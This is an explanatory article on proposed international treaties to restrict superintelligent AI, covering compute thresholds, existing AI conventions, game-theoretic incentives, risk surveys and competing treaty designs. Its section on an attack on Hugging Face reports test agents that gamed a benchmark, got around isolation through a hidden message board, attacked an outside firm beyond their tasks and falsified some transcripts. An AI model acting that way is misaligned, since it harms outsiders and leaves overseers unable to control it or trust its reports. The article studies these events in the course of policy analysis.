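# An international treaty on superintelligent AI, and caution while AI is deployed in the economy

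## Superintelligence, treaties and the terms of the debate

An international treaty on superintelligent AI would be an agreement among states to prohibit, limit or supervise the development of AI systems far more capable than people. No such treaty exists. The idea gained wide public attention in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A month later, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, published a complete draft treaty. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills for national bans in September 2026, but by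 December no government had enacted one.

The debate is about whether states should jointly restrain the most powerful AI systems, and how such restraint fits with using AI widely in the economy. People can and do answer these questions separately. Someone may want to halt the development of more capable models, for example, and still want hospitals and factories to adopt existing ones quickly. But the questions are hard to separate in practice, because the chips that train new models can also run old ones, so a limit on chips affects both.

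### What the systems are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive domains. A single AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft a legal argument and learn an unfamiliar trade from its manuals, each about as well as a capable person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. An example would be a system that outdid the best physicists, programmers, military planners and negotiators at their own work. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they are not ASI because they are superhuman at only one task.

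People use the term more loosely than these definitions suggest. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that AI developers define superintelligence in several ways, though the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Even with the stricter wording, people can disagree about what "substantially" and "nearly all" mean. Opponents of a ban emphasize this problem, since a law against ASI must distinguish it from advanced AGI before anyone has built either. Drafters have therefore put much of their effort into quantities that an inspector could measure, such as computation.

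A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In December 2026, examples included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As better models appear, a rule written for "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless its drafters define the term another way.

By then frontier models could write and correct substantial software, answer expert questions in many fields and help with research in mathematics and science. They were less consistent at ordinary professional work. A model could draft a contract or a market analysis in minutes, but someone who knew the subject still had to check it for invented facts and missed points. None of this amounted to ASI, although the leading developers also had stronger models they had not released.

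People's worries about the next step involve alignment and recursive self-improvement. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a coding agent edits a test so that its faulty program passes, that is a small failure of alignment. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. For example, a model designs a better training method, developers use it to train a successor, and the successor designs an even better method. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned, in a passage Giella quotes, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over this process if it runs "fully unconstrained".

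### Training, inference and chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those parameters from data, before or between periods of use. In a typical large run, thousands of chips process a huge body of text over weeks or months, adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks, such as drafting a letter.

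One way to reconcile restraint with economic use is a treaty that restricts only training and leaves existing models in use. The separation is imperfect because AI agents that do AI research are also performing inference, which such a treaty would not restrict, and because a data center looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training models or running them.

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, seek approval for it or abandon it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) poses "systemic risk", and requires its developer to notify the European Commission.

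An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of these steps in parallel. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, became the common yardstick, and an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. A data center with 10,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, therefore has 20,000 H100-equivalents. At the numerical precision commonly used in training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real runs achieve only part of that. Suppose they achieve 40 percent. Then 1,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in

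10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. Ten thousand would need 29 days. A cap on FLOP limits how large a run may become, while a cap on chips limits how fast anyone could get there, including someone who had decided to cheat.

### Treaties and weaker instruments

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The basic rule, set down in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that parties must carry out their treaties in good faith. No world police force enforces this rule, so a treaty on dangerous technology depends heavily on verification, the methods parties use to check that others are complying, and on how they are prepared to respond to a breach. A treaty also creates no duties for states that do not join it.

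Much of what governments have produced on AI falls short of a treaty. A declaration, for example, records a shared view without creating legal duties. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

A voluntary commitment is a promise, often made by companies, that depends on the goodwill of those who make it. Technology executives signed one at the White House on September 29, 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the US vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at the event. Such promises can change what companies do, sometimes quickly, but no foreign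 government can hold a company to them as it could hold a state to a treaty.

A dialogue between governments is an arrangement to talk, which may lead to a treaty but doesn't forbid anything by itself. For example, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

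States usually join a major treaty in two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which endorses the text and signals that it intends to join. While it decides whether to join, it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the terms. It then ratifies the treaty, formally accepting the terms, normally after some domestic approval. For an agreement that counts as a treaty under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, so the United States can sign a treaty and go years without ratifying it. A treaty usually takes effect only when a minimum number of states have ratified it.

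Many treaties let a party withdraw lawfully after giving notice, and its duties continue until the notice period ends. The length of that period would matter a good deal in a treaty on ASI, because it determines how much warning the remaining parties would get. A state that already had the chips could use the period to prepare a forbidden training run and start it on the day its obligations ended.

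### A binding AI treaty that leaves superintelligence alone

One binding treaty on AI has already been signed. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) described the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

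The convention deals with the effect of AI on people's rights. Parties must take measures to protect privacy, equality and democratic processes where AI is involved, and must give people an effective way to complain. They must also assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party sets up its own independent oversight and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention does not provide for international inspectors. If parties disagree about what it means, they settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means.

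This text would do little to stop someone from building a superintelligence. Article 3 excludes national defense and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use". This covers the training of a new frontier model and the models that developers keep for internal use while they work on the next one, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. The research exclusion does not apply to testing that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could argue that experiments with a dangerous enough system fall under this exception, but each party would judge its own laboratories, without a FLOP or capability threshold to apply.

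Article 16 is the closest the convention comes to a prohibition. It requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party can comply by making the assessment, even if it bans nothing. The article also applies to uses of AI, whereas the proposed treaties on ASI mainly target development.

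Parties may also choose whether to apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to declarations collected in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine opted for other measures.

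The convention was also not in force. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. The United States had signed but not ratified, and China was not on the list. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union is not a member state, so four more ratifications were needed, including three from member states. The convention would then enter into force no sooner than three months after the fifth ratification.

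The European Union took 20 months to ratify the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence after signing it on the opening day in 2024. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified the convention on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Leaving would be much faster. A party may withdraw at any time, and its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so notice received on January 10 would end its obligations on May 1.

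States might be able to add limits on ASI to this convention. The preamble anticipates further agreements on specific issues, and parties already undertake to exchange information, as appropriate, about serious risks, including those that arise in research. But an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. China, which did not help draft the convention, could join only by invitation after it enters into force, a procedure the European Commission (2025) described when it proposed ratification. A new treaty among the states that have most of the chips might be simpler.

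### "Super intelligence" in US government usage

Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. President Donald Trump made the change on September 29 in an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Giella reported that Trump said in December, "It's not artificial, it's super." Some agencies were still writing "AI" then.

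The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new one, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. An order of January 2025, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, used the definition of AI in a federal statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people. A program that scores loan applications fits that definition, so it counts as super intelligence in the new federal vocabulary.

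The new wording has spread into diplomacy. According to CBS News, the White House announced that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed at the summit that produced the channel for AI incidents to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A "super intelligence dialogue" between the two governments might therefore cover chatbots, military software or trade in chips but not ASI. The spelling does not reliably show which meaning is intended, because news reports on the order write the term both as one word and as two. The bills introduced in London and Washington that month use "artificial superintelligence" in the older, narrower sense of systems that surpass people.

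## Why governments would act together rather than alone

The bills introduced in London and Washington would bind only developers within reach of British or American law. Supporters of a treaty think national laws cannot deal with ASI, however well drafted. They argue that ASI might escape human control or be misused, and that the harm would cross borders and might be irreversible. If so, a state that stopped development on its own would lose its lead and still face the danger.

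*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains the MIRI draft agreement, attributes the difficulty of controlling AI to the way developers make current models. Training automatically sets billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give a model a chosen goal or reliably predict how it will act in unfamiliar situations. Developers still fail at easier problems, such as stopping users from getting forbidden answers from a model. An artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction to prevent people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that ignores human survival.

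Even if an AI did exactly as it was told, a government or criminal group could misuse it for cyberattacks, new biological weapons or mass surveillance. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive these harms, and they give more weight to loss of control because it could be permanent.

Banning ASI at home would not protect a country from an uncontrolled ASI built abroad, whereas banning an unsafe car protects its own roads whatever its neighbors do. Regulators usually learn from accidents, as they have in aviation, but after a permanent loss of control they would have no chance to apply the lesson.

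### How much time a lone pause would gain

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

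The gap then seems to have narrowed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. On December 3 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public American model had reached 93 days earlier. That is about half of MIRI's estimate.

Overall scores can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is at particular tasks. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind at hacking. In 41 attempts at attacking a browser's software, it never gained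 the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The gap may also widen again. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the gap at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on another's outputs.

If the United States paused alone, it might gain between three and nine months before a Chinese developer matched today's best public models. It could gain more if Chinese progress depends on copying American models, since there would be no new ones to copy. But a developer that caught up would not yet have ASI, and nobody knows how much further it would have to go. A joint pause by the United States and China would not be enough either. Scher and colleagues expect that without wider enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

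### A game between two states

Whether a state would keep an agreement depends heavily on how large it thinks the risk is. Suppose two states each choose whether to develop ASI or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration. If only one state develops ASI and does so safely, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20. If both hold back, each gets 60. If both develop it safely, each gets 50. If either or both develop it, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves each with −300.

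If a state expects its rival to hold back, it can get 60 by holding back too. Developing would give it, on average,

100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*.

This is less than 60 only when *p* is above 0.1, so restraint is the best reply to restraint only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. The other average payoffs are calculated the same way.

| Choices | Average payoff to the first state | At 5% risk | At 15% risk |
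|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First state develops, rival holds back | 100 − 400*p* | 80 | 40 |
| Both develop | 50 − 350*p* | 32.5 | −2.5 |
| First state holds back, rival develops | 20 − 320*p* | 4 | −28 |

At 5 percent this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state is better off developing regardless of what the other does, but both are worse off if both develop than if both hold back. Trust alone wouldn't remove the incentive to cheat, since a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 20 by cheating. The treaty therefore needs a penalty that averages more than 20 per violation, counting the violations that go undetected. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations, the penalty for each one caught would have to be more than 40.

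At 15 percent the states are in an assurance game, in which each does best by matching the other. Neither wants to break a working agreement, since keeping it yields 60 and breaking it yields 40, but each would develop if it expected the other to do so. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 56 percent chance that its rival will too. Trust and verification could provide that confidence without heavy penalties.

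The two governments may disagree about the risk. If one puts it at 5 percent and the other at 15, the first still gains by cheating, and the second has good reason to expect the first to cheat. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both the United States and China had expressed concerns about AI, but a government can be concerned and still put the risk below 10 percent.

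A race could also increase the danger by leading both sides to take less care. Suppose the risk is 15 percent with one developer but more than about 22 percent with two. A state would then do better to hold back even if its rival went ahead, which is the only case in the game where stopping alone makes sense.

### What experts think the risk is

No one can calculate *p* from past cases, so estimates of it are judgments. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. By the count Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, assuming someone develops AI that can outperform people at every task. At the median estimate, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but a large minority put the risk at or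 above the point where restraint becomes the best reply to restraint.

These answers don't measure the risk of an unrestrained race, because respondents could factor in any precautions they expected, possibly including a treaty. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilization. Critics complained more broadly, in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that attention to speculative disasters distracts people from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey's lead researcher replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings.

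Newer surveys disagree sharply, partly because they asked different people different questions. In late 2025 a team at University College London reported on what worried more than 4,000 AI researchers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concluded that existential risk was not a major concern for most of them. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who go to such a summit are probably already worried, so their median is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes.

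Governments cannot get a firm estimate from the surveys, and reasonable readings fall on both sides of 10 percent. A treaty that relied on shared alarm alone could fail if one party's estimate was low or later fell. Including penalties as well as verification would be safer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Evidence about control can also come from how AI systems behave. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and used the store to set up a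 message board.

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The agents worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but their written reasoning showed that they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. They spent days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI had not included one as far as METR could tell, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers.

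The agents also divided up the work, with one issuing hundreds of assignments. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

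The investigation was independent but limited. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts, and described the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. Redwood Research notes that the scope left out two things OpenAI had disclosed: agents had used unauthorized message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

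These agents were far from ASI, and OpenAI said that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold (Defense One, 2026). That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about the internal work in which a company tests new models and might use them to build their successors. The incident also shows that a failure can harm outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents, and a government would have no more say over an experiment in another country.

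In September, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The attack is evidence that companies can lose control of capable agents, but it can't show how likely a far more capable system would be to cause a catastrophe.

### Whether progress is speeding up

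The time left for negotiation depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure is pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models since 2022. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

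The acceleration may have a more ordinary cause than AI rapidly improving itself. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. If so, much of the acceleration was delayed catching up and may not last.

Evidence from Anthropic has prompted a similar dispute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded from a METR assessment of the company that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. He took this as strong evidence that AI would fully automate the research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate to superintelligence. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the online commentator nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's rate of improvement had roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each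 company had sped up once, perhaps because they adopted the same training methods at different times.

AI developers take the possibility of runaway progress seriously. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in December and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's proposal that companies adopt common limits on their models. A company that observes such a limit while its competitors don't faces much the same problem as a state that pauses alone.

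### Doubts about the danger

Someone who thinks ASI is decades away can reasonably object that a treaty would impose burdens now to prevent something that may not happen for a long time. The technology might also change so much by then that today's rules would not cover it. Supporters reply that treaties take years to negotiate and that a late start would make this one harder to enforce, because chips would be more widespread and training methods more efficient. The dispute about acceleration is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because progress could be fast enough to leave little time even if gw and nostalgebraist are right about 2026. Governments could also prepare inspection methods now and delay the strictest limits, which would do less harm if the sceptics turned out to be right.

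An ASI could do harm without being hostile. Some people doubt that it would be hostile. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for example, has long argued that the drive to dominate is a product of evolution and that intelligent machines need not have it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a good score on a test, and nothing METR found suggests that they bore the company any ill will. Sceptics can fairly reply that this experiment was badly designed, and that developers can learn to isolate agents and remove impossible tasks. The disagreement is then about whether developers will fix such faults before systems become too capable for people to correct.

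### The argument for keeping a national lead

Some people accept that ASI is dangerous and still think a democracy should build it first. They fear that an authoritarian government would use ASI to entrench its rule and coerce other countries. That government might find it easier to hide a forbidden project, since it has no free press to expose one. A democracy with a comfortable lead could slow down near the end and spend the time on safety. If it signed an agreement instead, it would give up that lead in exchange for a promise.

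To represent this view in the game, suppose being left behind is worth −200 instead of 20. At a 15 percent risk, a state would still prefer mutual restraint to developing alone. But it would need to be about 91 percent confident that its rival was holding back before doing the same, up from 56 percent. Fear of the rival is therefore a reason to demand much better verification, and to refuse an agreement that can't provide it.

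The claim about safety is harder for supporters of a treaty to answer. If a careful leader could cut the risk to 5 percent by developing alone, its average payoff would be 80, and it would prefer developing alone to mutual restraint. Whether it could cut the risk that far depends heavily on the length of its lead. A three-month lead allows at most three months of extra safety work, and less if the leader wants to stay ahead. Competition between companies in the same country may eliminate even that time. The leader would also have to succeed in making ASI safe in the time it had, because an ASI that escaped its developers' control would be as dangerous if built in a democracy as anywhere else.

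Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think continuing the race would create more. Someone who expects alignment to be manageable and doubts that inspectors could find a secret Chinese project could reasonably disagree. That objection would be stronger if the American lead were longer or inspection were less reliable.

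## What the main proposals would forbid, allow and create

Since 2023, campaigners and researchers have offered governments proposals that range from a single sentence to a treaty of fifteen articles. Most of them want to keep ASI from arriving before people can control it, but they disagree about whether a company could ever get permission to build a more capable model, which countries must join, and what inspectors should measure.

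### Where the proposals came from

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote an early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023). It would have states ban any AI system, civilian or military, trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Developers of systems between that cap and a lower threshold would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits. The draft would also ban AGI and ASI regardless of how much computation they need.

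Miotti's draft would require states to prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the cap, and its general obligations contain no exception for existing models. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own later draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took more than ten times as much computation as Miotti's cap allows. Taken literally, the treaty would have withdrawn GPT-4, the best-known AI model of 2023, from service. Parties would also promise to negotiate over an agency to check compliance, so the ban could take effect before the agency existed.

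The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a more permissive Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in 2024. It would let companies train very large models as long as they passed audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) details the provisions. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would set the amount of computation at which audits become compulsory and would examine a model's inner workings during development. Accredited private auditors could check the company's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to enforce a pause.

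On September 22, 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. In it, more than 200 politicians and scientists urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The three nonprofits behind the call left the list to governments but offered examples, including mass surveillance, the design of biological weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves without human control. They also wanted an independent organization to put the agreement into practice.

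The Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". It later passed 134,000 signatures, according to the institute's website. Supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

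The signatories did not all interpret the proposal the same way. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, Hardin (2026) quotes the AI scientist Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Other signatories wanted superintelligence stopped because they considered it unnecessary or immoral. People with these different views can sign the same short statement, but negotiators would have to choose between them when drafting a treaty.

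MIRI's draft agreement, published that November, is the most complete. Article I bans the development and deployment of ASI, and Article II defines the terms and thresholds. Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body to carry out the work. Article IV bans the largest training runs and puts medium-sized ones under supervision. Articles V to VII require states to gather AI chips into monitored facilities, track the manufacture and sale of new ones, and let inspectors check what the chips are computing. Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would lead toward ASI or make violations harder to detect. Article X deals with intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and Article XI with disputes. Article XII covers what states may do about a suspected ASI project, up to a military strike as a last resort.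 The remaining articles provide for tests of new models, amendments and withdrawal.

The draft would still allow people to use existing models and companies to build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, industrial automation and self-driving cars.

Miotti, who now runs the nonprofit ControlAI, has moved from proposing a cap on computation to proposing a ban defined by what the AI could do. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, he argued for banning systems that can outsmart and overpower humans. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June, Miotti (2026) called for the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement with verification. Members would respond to outsiders' attempts to build it with export controls, sanctions or intelligence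 cooperation. The article gives no threshold for the ban and no condition for lifting it. Miotti's September article on the Hugging Face attack made the same demand more urgently. That month, heads of state issued a joint Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, to which Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.

Other proposals would let a single international institution continue development that companies must stop. Scholefield and colleagues describe three such plans. Tolga Bilge proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would build models above a computation threshold and study alignment. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have a similar monopoly. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed an international joint AI lab for systems whose risk exceeds a "tolerable" level, and a ban on even riskier systems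 until adequate controls exist. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a national monopoly, in which the US government alone would take over the development of AGI.

| Proposal | What is forbidden | Who must join | Body created | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | AI above a computation cap; any AGI or ASI | Open to all states | Agency, to be negotiated later | Agency has "compelling evidence" that AGI and ASI can be safe |
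| Conditional treaty, 2025 | Development that public auditors find too risky | At least the US and China | Network of national institutes | Auditors' judgment, model by model |
| Red Lines call, 2025 | Uses and behaviors that governments select | Governments generally | Independent organization | Not stated |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | None | Scientific consensus and public support |
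| MIRI draft, 2025 | ASI, large training runs, some research | US and China, then others | Executive Council and technical body | Open, but would probably include proven alignment methods |
| ControlAI, 2026 | Developing superintelligence | US acts first, then others | Not stated | Not stated |
| Joint-lab plans | Advanced AI outside a shared laboratory | Varies | International laboratory | Varies |

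### A company plans a record training run

If a company trained a general-purpose model with ten times as much computation as anyone has used before, the training run would exceed every numerical limit in these proposals.

The 2023 treaty would require the company's government to forbid the run. MIRI's draft would also forbid it, but the company could keep serving customers with its existing models on monitored chips. The draft's technical body could authorize some specialized runs, such as those for medicine, but the draft is meant to prevent the training of general-purpose models of record size.

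The conditional treaty might let the company go ahead. If it rented its chips, the cloud provider would report how much computation the company used. Auditors would inspect its security and how it manages risk, and safety institutes would test the model at intervals during training. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below set limits, and they could stop the run partway through.

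With a joint laboratory, the company would have to leave the project to the laboratory's staff. Bilge's plan would forbid even them from carrying it out, because the run would exceed a further ceiling that applies to everyone.

The Red Lines call sets no size limit. If governments banned AI that copies itself without permission, a company could still train its model but would have to ensure that the model never did so.

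The Statement and ControlAI's proposal leave the most room for argument, since a larger model isn't necessarily superintelligent. The company might claim that it was building a better office assistant, though its publicity could count against that claim. Miotti quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describing OpenAI as above all "a superintelligence research company". A regulator who judged training runs by companies' stated aims might stop OpenAI's run and allow the same run at a company that described itself more modestly.

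### Prohibition or licensing

Licensing lets governments refuse dangerous projects while still allowing safe ones. It could also build on what governments already do. The British and American institutes have jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and nuclear operators and other high-risk businesses are used to audits of their security and management.

Auditing is difficult because the auditors have to know what to look for. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature and that small changes to a prompt can change the result considerably. Britain's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Tests can also overstate the danger, since a model that answers hard questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

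The conditional treaty's effect would therefore depend largely on what happens when auditors are unsure. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. An honest auditor might often be unable to reach either conclusion. The treaty could work much like a ban on the largest models if uncertainty is enough to stop a training run, but it might stop very little if runs can continue until the institutes find an unacceptable risk.

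Scher and colleagues reject licensing because they think nobody, including a regulator or international standards body, knows how to align an ASI. They also want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it, which would take more invasive inspections than controlling a few training sites. The attack on Hugging Face adds to this worry, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. An audit during development might find a dangerous ability by giving a model the chance to use it.

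That argument is strong for systems that could escape their testers but weaker for a model only slightly better than those already in use, and a ban would stop both. People who expect warning signs before the real danger have reason to prefer licenses, while those who expect a sudden jump in ability have reason to want a ban that starts well below the point where the jump might begin.

A joint laboratory could be safer than licensed companies because its managers would have no competitor to beat. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that participating states could balance development against safety research as they saw fit. But the laboratory would still need to solve the same alignment problem, and it would require a kind of cooperation that states have perhaps never achieved. If it succeeded, it could also become powerful compared with each of its founding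 states.

The conditional treaty therefore does not exempt international laboratories from its audits. Scher and colleagues would postpone a joint project and make it one possible condition for lifting the restrictions they propose. A laboratory founded at the start of a treaty might well attract scientists and reluctant governments, but it would also give the parties a shared interest in continuing to develop advanced AI.

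### Two countries or all of them

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead because most frontier development takes place there and a small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They expect other states to join once they understand the risk. States that join would receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and some that refuse would face sanctions.

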